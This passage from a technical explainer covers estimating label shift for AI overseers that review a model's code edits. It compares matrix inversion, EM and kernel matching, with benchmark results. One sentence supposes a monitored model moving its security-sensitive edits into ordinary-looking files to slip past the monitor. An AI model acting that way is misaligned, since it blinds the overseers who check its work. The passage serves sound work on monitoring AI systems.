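EM averages the probabilities, so their values matter. LEIP uses only the top label after rescaling, and that label can be right even when the probabilities are somewhat off. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that getting the top label right for *every* possible mix would require full calibration, but most realistic mixes require less.

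They compared LEIP with EM on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, using three strengths of shift and three sizes of calibration set. After recalibration with either of two methods that include a constant for each class, LEIP had lower error than EM in all 36 comparisons. Results were mixed for poorly calibrated probabilities, where a weaker requirement should matter most. After plain temperature scaling, LEIP did better than EM in all nine comparisons on CIFAR-10 and worse in all nine on the digits.

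LEIP also needs a tagger that is accurate as well as calibrated. With the hard tags of the running example, it would estimate the share of type B at 45%, the raw tag rate, because rescaling never changes which type is more likely for a given tag. Its starting assumption fails too, since 18% of the queries tagged "A" are really type B. LEIP's lead over EM on digits and small photographs may therefore not carry over to types of code edit, which are probably harder to tell apart.

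The advice about old shares may not always hold. In the same experiments, with temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, 2,500 labelled images and the strongest shift, EM's weight error was 0.0095 when Zhang and colleagues divided the final shares by average predictions, and 0.0025 when they divided by label counts. Alexandari and colleagues found the reverse for eye disease. After bias-corrected temperature scaling, both choices gave an error of 0.0032, so correcting the bias first is safer than relying on either choice.

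### Overseers with no training mix

A general-purpose model prompted to sort edits into types has never trained on a calibration set, so there are no known old shares to put into the formulas. Iqbal and colleagues instead use the model's average prediction over a sample of cases from the old mix, plus a small constant so that no share is zero. They call this an implicit prior. Alexandari and colleagues choose the old shares in the same way, and the calculation needs no labels.

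Iqbal and colleagues tested it on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a user-supplied list. The tasks came from five public datasets. For each dataset, they drew 50 target mixes at random around the training mix and resampled the test cases to match, changing only the class frequencies. They then measured Jev's expected calibration error with and without EM.

| Task (dataset) | Jev's calibration error without shift | Change due to EM under shift, in percentage points | 95% interval |
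|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to an assistant (CLINC150) | 0.7% | −0.1 | −0.3 to 0.0 |
| Requests to a home assistant (HWU64) | 3.6% | +0.1 | −0.3 to 0.5 |
| Financial sentiment (FPB) | 9.5% | −2.7 | −3.7 to −1.6 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 27.9% | −1.8 | −2.7 to −0.8 |
| Type of question (TREC-6) | 4.2% | −1.1 | −2.0 to −0.3 |

The improvements on financial sentiment and hate speech were statistically significant, but the one on question types was not after Iqbal and colleagues corrected for the 35 tests in their study. With five other sets of 50 mixes, the error fell by 1.7 to 2.5 points on financial sentiment and by 1.8 to 2.5 on hate speech, so the result doesn't depend on which set was drawn.

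Recalibrating with labels before running EM helped far more than EM alone. On hate speech under shift, EM alone reduced the calibration error from 27.1% to 25.4%, while bias-corrected temperature scaling followed by EM reduced it to 7.1%. Most of that gain came from fixing errors that Jev makes even when the mix hasn't changed. EM with an implicit prior can't fix those errors, and on unshifted samples, EM left Jev's error on these two datasets almost unchanged.

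Jev's implicit prior was far from the actual class shares on both datasets where EM helped. It put 41% of the financial sentences in the neutral class, when 60% belonged there. But when Iqbal and colleagues used the actual shares instead, EM made the calibration error on both datasets worse than no correction did, for Jev and for every other untrained model they tried. Another label-free remedy, which divides the probabilities by the model's answers to empty inputs such as "N/A", increased the error even more. It raised Jev's error on financial sentiment from 10.7% to 47.2%.

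The implicit prior doesn't guarantee that the estimated mix is right. It ensures that EM reports no change when there is none, but matching the average doesn't make the individual probabilities correct. The main results are also only indirect evidence about the estimated mix, because they concern the calibration of Jev's answers. Iqbal and colleagues compared the estimated mix with the true one in a separate simulation with deliberately distorted probabilities. The estimates got worse as calibration worsened, especially for underconfident models, but they stayed much closer to the true mix than the old shares were.

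EM also can't correct a probability of exactly zero, because rescaling zero gives zero. Jev, whose interface rounds probabilities to two decimals, gave the correct answer a probability of zero in 0.4% to 7% of test cases, depending on the dataset. If a prompted tagger reports a 0% chance of type B for some security-sensitive edits, EM can't count those edits as type B.

A developer who uses a prompted tagger should therefore keep some cases from the old mix, even unlabelled ones. If the implicit prior were calculated from the new queries instead, their average prediction would match the assumed old shares by construction, and EM would show no change even if the mix had shifted. In the running example, the developer already has a labelled calibration set and can use it to correct a prompted tagger's bias, just as for a trained one.

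## Estimating the new mix by kernel matching

Kernel matching can work without a tagger, unlike matrix inversion and EM, which both start from a tagger's answers. The developer measures some features of the labelled calibration cases and of the queries, then looks for the mix of types that would make the calibration cases' average features match those of the queries.

Suppose the developer records whether each edit mentions a password or key (1 for yes, 0 for no) and how many functions it changes.

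| | Mentions a password or key | Functions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Type A average | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Type B average | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Calibration set average | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| New queries' average | 0.45 | 1.5 |

If edits of each type look the same as before and *b* is the share of type B, then

0.45 = 0.2 + 0.5*b* and 1.5 = 1.0 + 1.0*b*.

Both equations give *b* = 50%.

In real samples, the features rarely give exactly the same estimate. If the queries' averages were 0.43 and 1.56, the first feature would give a share of 46% and the second 56%. Kernel matching picks the share that minimizes the squared distance between predicted and observed averages, which is 54% here. The second feature has four times the influence because the types differ by 1.0 on it and by only 0.5 on the first. Measuring a feature in different units would change the estimate, so the developer's choices of features and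 scaling matter a lot.

### One weight per type

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*, introduced this approach to label shift. Let *μ*ₜ be the average features of type *t* in the calibration set and *μ*_q the average features of the queries. The method chooses importance weights *w*(*t*) that minimize

‖ Σₜ *w*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *μ*ₜ − *μ*_q ‖²,

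where no weight is negative and the new shares *w*(*t*)*p*(*t*) add up to 1. In the example, the weights are again 0.625 for type A and 2.5 for type B. They move the calibration average from (0.30, 1.2) to (0.45, 1.5).

An older form of kernel mean matching, designed for covariate shift, gives every case its own weight. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method that also weights individual cases. It uses the weighting that changes the calibration data least while still matching the queries' average features.

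Weighting cases individually rather than by type can give the wrong estimate of an overseer's accuracy. If the tag were the only feature, every calibration case tagged "B" would get a weight of 0.45/0.24, or about 1.9, whatever its true type. Type B would then make up 33% of the reweighted set. If the overseer's mistakes within each type are unrelated to the tags, its estimated accuracy would be 86.8% instead of the correct 82.5%. The 33% and 86.8% figures would be right if the chance of type B given a tag had stayed the same, but under label shift it rises. Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues build in the label shift assumption by giving all cases of a type the same weight.

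### From a few features to a kernel

A few averages can miss large differences. In an example from Amoukou and colleagues, one set of numbers is half −1 and half +1, and another is half −2 and half +2. Both sets average zero, but their squares average 1 and 4, so adding the square of each number as a second feature separates them. More features reveal more differences, and with a kernel we can use infinitely many without computing any of them.

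A kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) is a similarity score for two cases. It equals the sum of the products of their features. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp( −‖*x* − *x*′‖² / 2σ² ),

which is 1 for identical cases and close to 0 for very different ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The features behind this kernel form an infinite list, and their average over a distribution is the distribution's *kernel mean embedding*.

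The distance between two embeddings is the *maximum mean discrepancy*. Its square is the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between the two. For the sets {−1, 1} and {−2, 2}, with σ = 1, the squared distance is 0.57 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.31 = 0.45. This is above zero, so the kernel separates the sets even though their averages are equal.

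The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from an equivalent definition in *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample Problem* (2008). The distance is the largest difference between the two samples' averages for any function in a chosen class of smooth functions. The class must be rich enough that only identical distributions have a distance of zero, but restricted enough that the estimate converges quickly as the samples grow.

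To estimate a mix of two types, the developer needs only average similarities. Write *K*(A, q) for the average similarity between a type A calibration case and a query, and similarly for other pairs of groups. The best-fitting share of type B is

*b* = [ *K*(B, q) − *K*(A, q) + *K*(A, A) − *K*(A, B) ] / [ *K*(A, A) + *K*(B, B) − 2*K*(A, B) ].

If the averages are *K*(A, A) = 0.50, *K*(B, B) = 0.40, *K*(A, B) = 0.20, *K*(A, q) = 0.35 and *K*(B, q) = 0.30, then *b* = 0.25/0.50, or 50%.

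### What the method assumes

Like matrix inversion, kernel matching requires label shift and calibration cases of every type. It also needs two conditions on the types and the kernel:

1. The distributions of the types are linearly independent, so that no type looks like a mixture of the others. With the two features above, a third type that averaged 0.45 and 1.5 would be indistinguishable from equal parts of A and B.
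2. The kernel is *characteristic*, which means that different distributions always have different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel has this property. A short list of features doesn't, so the developer has to check that the averages of the types are linearly independent.

*Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Class Ratio Estimation* (Iyer, Nath and Sarawagi, 2014) proves that under such conditions the estimate converges to the true mix, and its squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*n*.

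Matching on the edits themselves can reveal shifts in the mix that a tagger hides, such as encryption edits replacing login edits. If the two kinds of edit use different libraries, matching on library names could detect the swap, as long as the calibration labels distinguish the two.

The developer may not even need labels for every type. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data through the lens of kernel embedding* (2025) develops an estimator for data in which only one class has labels. The running example shows why this is possible. If the developer had labelled only type B edits but knew that they made up 20% of the old cases, subtraction would give the average for type A:

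[ (0.30, 1.2) − 0.2 × (0.7, 2.0) ] / 0.8 = (0.2, 1.0).

### Choosing the bandwidth

If σ is very large, all pairs of cases have a similarity near 1, and the embeddings of the types almost coincide. If σ is very small, each case resembles only itself, and the averages depend almost entirely on which cases were sampled. A common rule, the median trick, sets σ to the median distance between cases without taking into account the types that the kernel is supposed to separate.

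Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif (2023), in *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching*, derive a better criterion from their error bound. In simplified form,

‖estimated mix − true mix‖ ≤ (constant/√Δ) × (1/√*n*_min + 1/√*m*),

where *n*_min is the number of calibration cases of the rarest type and *m* the number of queries. For two types, Δ is half the squared distance between their embeddings. The developer picks the σ that makes Δ largest, which requires only the labelled calibration set. The bound is too loose to serve as an error bar. With 200 type B calibration cases, 1,000 queries and a Gaussian kernel that separates the types perfectly, it still allows an error of 72 percentage points in the share of type B at 95% confidence.

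Iyer and colleagues also test kernels empirically. They resample the labelled data into artificial query sets with known mixes and favor kernels that recover those mixes. A developer could do the same with sets that are 10%, 30% and 50% type B. In Iyer and colleagues' experiments, choosing one kernel by cross-validation gave much more accurate estimates than setting the kernel width with the formula that Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues had used. A weighted combination of kernels, chosen with both the error bound and the artificial sets, reduced the error by up to another 40%. Using both criteria worked better overall than using either alone.

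### The cost of comparing every pair

When Lipton and colleagues ran the original code, they could use at most about 8,000 cases. The code builds a table of similarities between all pairs of cases and inverts it, which takes time proportional to the cube of the number of cases. They couldn't run the code on the CIFAR-10 photographs at all.

The developer can avoid the inversion when the types are discrete. In Iyer and colleagues' version, the only unknowns are each type's share of the mix, and the calculation uses the data only to compute average similarities between groups. The developer still has to compare every pair of examples, so doubling the size of both samples quadruples the number of comparisons.

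*Random Fourier features* remove the pairwise comparisons. The developer draws *D* random directions and frequencies, then records the cosine and sine of each case's position along each direction. Multiplying two cases' matching features, summing the products and scaling the sum approximates the cases' Gaussian similarity, so averaging the features within each type approximates the embedding. The time is proportional to *D*(*n* + *m*). On two datasets of five million five-dimensional points each, Dussap and colleagues solved the matching problem in under a second, compared with almost two minutes for the exact kernel. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning via Multi-task Averaging of Kernel Mean Embeddings* (2026) bounds how far the approximate distance can be from the exact one.

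This version also lets a company that doesn't want to keep old code delete the calibration edits and store only one list of averages per type. The exact kernel needs the edits for every new batch of queries.

### Why raw inputs hurt

A code edit can have thousands of features, such as a count for every word in it, and most of them have nothing to do with its type. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features with a variance of 1, and only one of them differs between the types, by 2. The true squared distance between the types' averages is 4. With 800 type A cases and 200 type B cases, sampling noise adds about 1,000/800 + 1,000/200 = 6.25 to the measured squared distance. On half-and-half queries, the estimated share of type B would be about

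(0.5 × 4 + 1.25) / (4 + 6.25) = 32%,

and more queries wouldn't correct it. Matching on the one useful feature would give almost exactly 50%.

The kernel formula has the same bias if *K*(A, A) and *K*(B, B) include each case's comparison with itself. Leaving out those comparisons removes the bias, but the irrelevant features still add random error.

*Class Probability Matching Using Kernel Methods for Label Shift Adaptation* (2023) argues for using kernels to match class probabilities rather than whole feature distributions. Label shift involves only one unknown ratio per class, whereas covariate shift involves one for every possible input.

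### Matching any features at all

Dussap and colleagues place these methods in one framework, *distribution feature matching*. The developer may choose any bounded features, as long as the average feature vectors of the types are linearly independent. The developer then finds the mix whose predicted average is closest to the queries' average.

| Features of each case | Resulting method |
|---|---|
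| The tagger's hard label, as a 0 or 1 for each type | Matrix inversion (BBSE) |
| The tagger's probability for each type | The soft version of matrix inversion |
| The infinite list behind a Gaussian kernel | Kernel mean matching |
| Random cosines and sines | An approximation to kernel mean matching |

For the tagger in the running example, the average features are (0.90, 0.10) for type A, (0.20, 0.80) for type B and (0.55, 0.45) for the queries. The query average is halfway between the other two, so matching gives type B a share of 50%, the same as inversion. Dussap and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree if matching is allowed to return negative shares. Forbidding negative shares gave slightly better results in their experiments.

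Their error bound also improves on the one for BBSE. For this tagger, √Δ is the difference between the two "B" tag rates, 0.70. Lipton and colleagues' σ_min was only 0.15, because it also depends on how rare type B is in the calibration set.

Richer features give more equations than hard tags, which give only as many as there are unknown shares. Any mismatch left after the best fit can then be a warning that the types themselves have changed, not just their shares.

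The features can also come from inside a trained network, which has discarded much of the irrelevant detail. Dussap and colleagues cite earlier work that alternates between estimating the mix and training the network's features, so that each class looks the same in source and target once transformed, even if the raw inputs differ. For code review, useful features would be unaffected by, say, a change in how the student names its files.

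A related method, KDEy, models the whole distribution of the tagger's probabilities within each type, as Damke and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift*, explain. The kernel has a different job here. It smooths the probabilities observed on calibration cases into a density, and its bandwidth is again a setting to choose. One version of KDEy finds the mix that maximizes

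Σₓ log [ Σₜ *q*(*t*) × density of *x*'s probabilities within type *t* ].

This has the same form as EM's log-likelihood, but KDEy measures how often cases of each type receive given probabilities from the tagger, instead of assuming those probabilities are correct. A tagger that outputs 80% when it should output 67% therefore doesn't distort the estimated mix, provided there are enough calibration cases to estimate the densities.

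### When each type also shifts and stretches

Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues also consider *generalized target shift*, in which both the mix and the distribution of inputs within each type change. They restrict the change within each type to a shift in location and a change of scale. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) expresses this with an invertible matrix *W*ₜ and a vector *c*ₜ for each type *t*. Among inputs of type *t*, *W*ₜ*x* + *c*ₜ has the same distribution in one dataset as *x* has in the other. The developer has to find the weights and transformations together, so that the reweighted and transformed calibration data match the queries.

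Averages alone can't show whether the mix of edits changed or the edits within a type changed. The queries' average of 1.5 functions per edit fits a half-and-half mix of unchanged types, but it fits the old 80/20 mix equally well if routine edits now change about 1.4 functions on average instead of 1.0. To tell which happened, the developer has to look at the shape of the distribution, which a characteristic kernel captures.

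Even the full shape of the length distribution may not be enough to identify the mix. Suppose query lengths form two bell curves, with 30% of edits around 20 lines and 70% around 60 lines. If both types had bell-shaped lengths in the calibration set, either could have moved to either position, because shifting and stretching can turn any bell curve into any other, so the share of type B could be 30% or 70%. If the lengths of type B edits were instead strongly skewed, the developer could tell which cluster was type B. In general, the mix is identifiable if all the shifted and stretched versions of the types' distributions are linearly independent and no version of one type coincides with a version of another.

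Other methods restrict the change in different ways. *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift* (2020) pairs old and new classes by how far their data would have to move. This pairing is correct if, for example, all classes have shifted by the same amount. That assumption would resolve the bell-curve example. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) looks for components of the input that stay stable within each class after a location-scale correction, while estimating the new mix. The remaining components can change more freely.

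Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, instead allow the frequency of each input within a class to change by a factor *h*(*x*) that is the same for every class. For example, long edits might double from 20% to 40% of each class. The mix is identifiable if the class distributions are linearly independent and every class still occurs. The developer doesn't need to know *h* because it drops out when they maximize the likelihood over the class shares. EM with correct probabilities therefore still finds the right mix. Matching average features generally would not find it, because the averages within each class have changed.

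None of these assumptions holds when a student moves only its security-sensitive edits into ordinary-looking files. File names don't shift or stretch like numbers, and routine edits in those files haven't become more common by the same factor as the security-sensitive ones.

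## How the three kinds of estimator compare

In the running example, matrix inversion, EM and kernel matching all estimate the share of type B as 50%, with slightly different precision. With 1,000 queries and exactly known calibration rates, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for inverting the hard tags and 2.0 for EM on the four grades of confidence. Matching on a single feature (whether an edit mentions a password or key) has a larger standard error of √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) / 0.50, or 3.1 points, because this feature separates the types less well than the tagger does.

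A false assumption can cause far more error, as the biased tagger did in EM's estimate. The choice of estimator therefore depends mostly on which requirements the developer can meet.

| | Matrix inversion (BBSE, RLLS) | EM | Kernel and feature matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs for each case | a hard answer, or a probability | calibrated probabilities | features, with or without a tagger |
| Use of the labelled cases | measuring tag rates within each type | recalibrating the probabilities | averaging features within each type |
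| Computing cost after any tagging | a small set of equations | a few cheap rounds, or hundreds with a poor tagger | every pair of cases for an exact kernel; one pass with random features |
| Main source of error | sampling noise, which a poor tagger magnifies | biased probabilities, which more queries don't fix | irrelevant features, or a bad choice of scale or bandwidth |
| Warning sign | negative shares, or σ_min close to zero | a reported shift on held-out calibration cases | a large mismatch after the best fit |

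An estimate can be wrong without showing any of these signs, as EM's can when the tagger is overconfident.

### Tests on images

Lipton and colleagues compared BBSE with kernel mean matching on handwritten digits, at three strengths of shift. BBSE used half of the labelled images to train its tagger and the other half to measure the confusion matrix. The kernel method worked on raw pixels and could use all the labels for matching. BBSE's error still fell faster as the datasets grew, up to about 8,000 images, the most the kernel code could handle.

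The raw pixels were probably more to blame than the kernel. *Kernel Density Estimation for Multiclass Quantification* (Moreo, González and del Coz, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that matched histograms without a kernel, in which histograms of a classifier's probabilities gave clearly better estimates than histograms of the raw features. Random Fourier features have since removed the size limit, and the paper cites work by Dussap and colleagues as a sign that feature matching can be competitive.

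Alexandari and colleagues compared EM with BBSE and RLLS. The table gives the mean squared error in the importance weights, averaged over 100 experiments. BBSE and RLLS use probabilities here, and the last three columns use bias-corrected temperature scaling.

| Test | Labelled images | EM, no recalibration | EM | BBSE | RLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), strong shift | 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.0014 | 0.0082 | 0.0072 |
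| CIFAR-10, mild shift | 2,000 | 0.0022 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), strong shift | 7,000 | 2.26 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-100, mild shift | 10,000 | 0.37 | 0.095 | 0.101 | 0.083 |
| Eye disease, healthy share cut from 73% to 50% | 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1.44 | 0.87 |

Recalibrated EM does much better than BBSE and RLLS when the shift is strong. When the shift is mild, the methods are nearly level on CIFAR-10, and RLLS is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100. Recalibration hardly changes the results for BBSE and RLLS on CIFAR-10, so a developer who can't recalibrate would do better there with either of them than with EM.

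With 1,000 labelled images from the eye-disease data, BBSE using hard tags had an average squared error of 1,087, compared with 1.4 for RLLS using the same tags. A few measured matrices that were close to having no inverse would be enough to produce such a large average. With 1,500 images, BBSE's error fell to 1.7.

Garg and colleagues found that the confusion-matrix methods had 2 to 10 times the squared error of recalibrated EM, with the largest gap under severe shifts. Using 2 to 10 times as much data would reduce squared error by roughly the same factor. EM is more accurate because it uses detail in the probabilities that a confusion matrix discards (see the section on EM).

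### The LeQua competitions

Quantification researchers have tested the same estimators on text in two competitions called LeQua. *A Detailed Overview of LeQua@CLEF 2022* (Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, 2022) covers the first, and *An Overview of LeQua 2024* (2024), by the same four organizers, covers the second. Both used Amazon product reviews. In one task, the methods estimated the shares of positive and negative reviews after training on 5,000 labelled reviews. In another, they estimated the shares of 28 product categories after training on 20,000. Each task had 5,000 test batches, and the organizers drew each batch's mix at random from all possible mixes, so most shifts were large. In the two-class task of 2022, assuming the training mix still held gave an average error of 32 percentage points.

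The organizers ran the standard estimators, using logistic regression as the tagger. Each cell below gives the average error per class in percentage points, with the relative error in brackets. The relative error is the error divided by the class's true share, with a small adjustment for shares of zero.

| Method | 2022, 2 classes | 2022, 28 classes | 2024, 2 classes | 2024, 28 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
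| Counting the tags | 9.2 (1.08) | 1.41 (1.89) | 8.0 (0.98) | 1.66 (2.31) |
| Inversion, hard tags | 3.7 (0.17) | 1.84 (1.42) | 2.6 (0.16) | 1.64 (1.35) |
| Inversion, probabilities | 3.0 (0.15) | 1.58 (1.31) | 2.4 (0.13) | 1.55 (1.19) |
| EM | 2.5 (0.11) | 1.98 (1.18) | 2.1 (0.11) | 1.34 (1.16) |
| KDEy | – | – | 2.0 (0.10) | 1.37 (1.20) |

With two classes, every correction is much better than counting, and the 2024 organizers call this task almost a "solved problem". With 28 classes, the average share is 3.6%, so an error of 1.3 percentage points is more than a third of that.

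The ranking also depends on the error measure. In 2022, counting had the smallest absolute error of the four methods on 28 classes but the largest relative error. Misclassified reviews from other categories probably kept its counts from falling close to zero. The resulting error is small in percentage points but can be many times a rare class's true share. Relative error is the better guide when a developer needs importance weights. If a type's true share is 1.5%, an estimate of 3% is off by 1.5 points but doubles the type's weight.

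Tuning the tagger can matter more than the choice of estimator. A team from Dortmund entered the 2022 competition with what turned out to be almost ordinary EM, but tuned the underlying classifier thoroughly. On the 28 categories, their absolute error was 1.17 points, compared with 1.98 for the organizers' EM, and they had the lowest relative error of any entry.

The 2024 organizers write that many methods now clearly outperform EM. On the 28 categories, three teams had a lower relative error than EM, but only one of them also had a lower absolute error. With two classes, the winner's lead over EM in relative error was not statistically significant.

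Moreo and colleagues developed KDEy, which also did well in 2024. Earlier methods matched a separate histogram of the tagger's probabilities for each class, which loses information about how the probabilities vary together. A joint histogram for 28 classes would need about 23.5 million cells, even with only eight bins. KDEy needs no cells because it smooths over the observed lists of probabilities instead. Moreo and colleagues found that it was often more accurate than EM across 17 datasets.

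In 2024, a neural network that learned from whole batches with known mixes and used no tagger had the lowest relative error on the 28 categories, 0.92. Its absolute error was 2.10 points, worse than counting, probably because the team had trained it to minimize relative error.

### Small shifts and weak taggers

Correcting for a shift can make the estimate worse if the shift is small. In another LeQua 2024 task, each batch contained 200 reviews of one product, and the methods had to estimate the shares of one-star to five-star reviews. The organizers kept each product's natural mix. Averaging the tagger's probabilities gave an error of 0.067, and counting gave 0.080. EM gave 0.111, and the two versions of inversion gave 0.119 and 0.124. The organizers attribute this to smaller shifts. Reviews with the same star rating may also read differently from one product to another, which would break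 the label shift assumption. When the mix changes only occasionally, Lipton and colleagues suggest correcting only after the test detects a shift.

The quality of the tagger also affects the ranking. In *UniLeiden at LeQua2024*, Kloos (2024) trained 100 classifiers with different settings on the two-class task. With a good classifier, the most accurate estimators were EM and DyS, which matches histograms of the classifier's scores. With poor classifiers, median sweep and a variant of it were more stable. Median sweep repeats matrix inversion at every possible cutoff for assigning the tag "B". It discards the cutoffs where the tag rates of the two types differ by less than 25 points and takes the median of the remaining estimates. The worse tagger in the running example has a difference of only 10 points at its usual cutoff, so median sweep would discard that cutoff and use only cutoffs where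 the difference is at least 25 points.

Running several estimators takes little extra work and helps protect against choosing a poor one. *Enhancing Quantification through Meta-Learning* (Gomes et al., 2024) compared 11 estimators, not including EM, on 100 two-class datasets. DyS had the best average rank of any single method, and the median of five estimators picked at random did equally well. Inversion with probabilities ranked below inversion with hard tags, the reverse of the LeQua results, so using probabilities does not always improve inversion.

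Both the estimators and the taggers have changed since these competitions. LEIP, described in the section on EM, dates from 2026 and did better than EM on bias-corrected probabilities. The LeQua 2024 taggers worked from the output of ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, and a developer today can use a far more capable one. A better tagger should narrow the differences between estimators, because even counting would be exact with a perfect tagger, but it doesn't remove the need for recalibration, as Iqbal and colleagues' 2026 results for Jev show.

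### Choosing an estimator

For an LLM judge that answers only yes or no, matrix inversion is the natural choice, because EM would give the same estimate whenever inversion returns a valid mix. If the judge's answers vary from run to run, the developer could ask each question ten times and use the share of yes answers as a finer score. This takes ten times as many judge calls, and the developer would also have to measure the scores on the calibration set. The extra calls are most likely to be worthwhile when the type of interest is rare, because finer scores help most there.

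EM is a good choice if the classifier's probabilities are trustworthy, and it should be run after bias-corrected temperature scaling. KDEy is a good alternative if there are enough labelled cases of each type to estimate its densities, because it doesn't need calibrated probabilities. Either way, the developer should also run matrix inversion on the hard tags. If only the mix has changed and the probabilities are right, the two estimates should agree to within sampling error. The biased tagger would give 77% with EM and 50% with inversion, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 1,000 queries.

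A reward model scores each answer's quality, and that score may contain little information about the type of situation. The model's internal features probably contain more. The developer can train a small classifier on those features to predict the type, then proceed as for any other classifier. The LeQua 2024 baselines similarly used logistic regression on 256 features from a language model, and EM's error with two classes was about 2 points. Matching the average features directly is a useful second check, since it can reveal changes that don't show up in the small classifier's output.

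Estimation is hardest when there are many rare types and few labels. With 1,000 labelled cases, a type that makes up 1% of the calibration set has only about ten of them. An 80% tag rate measured on ten cases has a standard error of 13 percentage points. Plain inversion of hard tags is risky here, as the eye-disease results show. The developer can merge types that the tagger and the overseer both treat alike, and use any new labels for the rarest remaining types. A penalty on large shifts, as in RLLS, also helps prevent extreme weights.

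EM can have a penalty too. One LeQua 2024 team maximized the same likelihood as EM but added a penalty that favored even mixes. Its relative error on the 28 categories was 1.03, compared with 1.16 for EM. That penalty suited a competition whose test mixes were scattered around an even split. A penalty that favors the old mix makes more sense for an overseer whose mix usually changes little.

Before any queries arrive, developers can compare the candidates on artificial batches with known mixes, as Iyer and colleagues did with kernels. *QuaPy* (2021), an open-source Python library, provides many of the estimators and the tools for such trials. The batches should cover the sizes of shift that the developer expects, because the method that works best under extreme shifts may not work best under small ones. These trials can't measure how well an estimator works when cases change within a type,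 since every batch contains the same kinds of cases as the calibration set.

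## Reweighting verdicts, thresholds and training data

Whichever estimator the developer uses, it gives an importance weight of 0.625 for routine edits and 2.5 for security-sensitive changes. The developer can use these weights to correct the overseer's reported accuracy, its probabilities for individual edits and the thresholds for calling in a person, without new labels. Retraining a model with the weights is less certain to help. This section assumes the weights are correct, which requires that edits of each type still look the same and that the overseer errs on them as often as before.

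### The reported accuracy and what it costs

With these weights, the overseer's estimated error rate on the queries is 17.5%, as calculated earlier, so the developer should report an accuracy of 82.5% instead of 90%. The same weights correct any other average over the calibration set, such as the share of bad edits that the overseer accepts.

The corrected figure is less precise than the old one, because it depends heavily on the 200 type B cases. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry about as much information:

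(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*².

With 1,000 calibration cases, the weights add up to 800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5 = 1,000. Their squares add up to 800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5² = 1,562.5. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640.

The loss is larger still for the overseer's accuracy, because its verdicts on type B are more erratic. The standard error of the 82.5% estimate is 1.7 percentage points, about what 520 newly labelled queries would give. Uncertainty about the new mix raises it to 1.8 points, about what 430 would give. A calibration set with 500 cases of each type would be safer, because its effective size can't fall below 500 whatever the new mix, while the effective size of the 80/20 set falls to 200 if every query is type B.

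Weights can have a large effective sample size and still fail to correct for a shift. Afrin and Shihab tried to transfer an LLM judge's calibration from one task to another, using weights derived from a classifier trained to tell old questions from new ones. The tasks had almost no wording in common, so there were no similar old cases to weight up, and after clipping the weights were nearly equal. The median effective sample size was therefore 23.9 out of 24 cases, but weighted and unweighted calibration gave the same error.

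### Probabilities on a single edit

The weights also change what the tagger's probability means for one edit. In terms of odds, the correction is a single multiplication:

new odds of type B = old odds × *w*_B / *w*_A.

The ratio of the weights is 2.5/0.625 = 4. If an edit has a 50% chance of being type B on the calibration mix, its odds are 1 to 1. Multiplying by 4 makes them 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance. This is the rescaling step of EM, done once with the final mix.

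The developer can also leave the tagger's probabilities alone and move the cut-off. A new probability of 50% corresponds to an old one of 20%, so an edit is now "probably B" from 0.2 upward on the old scale. For any desired cut-off *c* and weight ratio *r*, the cut-off on the old scale is

*c* / [*c* + *r*(1 − *c*)].

Confident answers can become much less reliable this way. In the example from Iqbal and colleagues, a bank passes a message to a human whenever its model is less than 90% confident. Complaints then rise from one message in ten to four in ten, which makes the weight ratio 6. Before the rise, a message that the model rated 90% likely *not* to be a complaint had odds of 1 to 9 of being one. Afterwards the odds are 6 to 9, so the chance that it isn't a complaint is only 60%. The bank would still handle it without a human, because the model still reports 90% confidence.

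Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, bound the error of such corrected probabilities. Their version of the correction sorts cases into bins by the tagger's output and adjusts the measured share of each type in each bin. One part of the bound is the error in those measured shares, multiplied by twice the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. The other part comes from errors in the weights and is very conservative. If the developer put type B at 53% instead of 50%, this part would allow an error of 24 percentage points in the probability of type B, while the actual error for the edit above would be 2 points.

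Correction can also lose much of its benefit when the mix has to be estimated. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the share of correct answers fell by 25 points and nothing else changed. The judges' Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, was 0.233 without correction and 0.173 when corrected with the true class ratio. Correcting with a mix estimated by EM lowered the score only to 0.214, about a third of the possible improvement.

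A verdict can depend on the type too. Let *v* be the verdict "acceptable". Under label shift in the types, the chance that an edit is acceptable becomes

*q*(*v*|*x*) = Σₜ *q*(*t*|*x*) × *p*(*v*|*x*,*t*).

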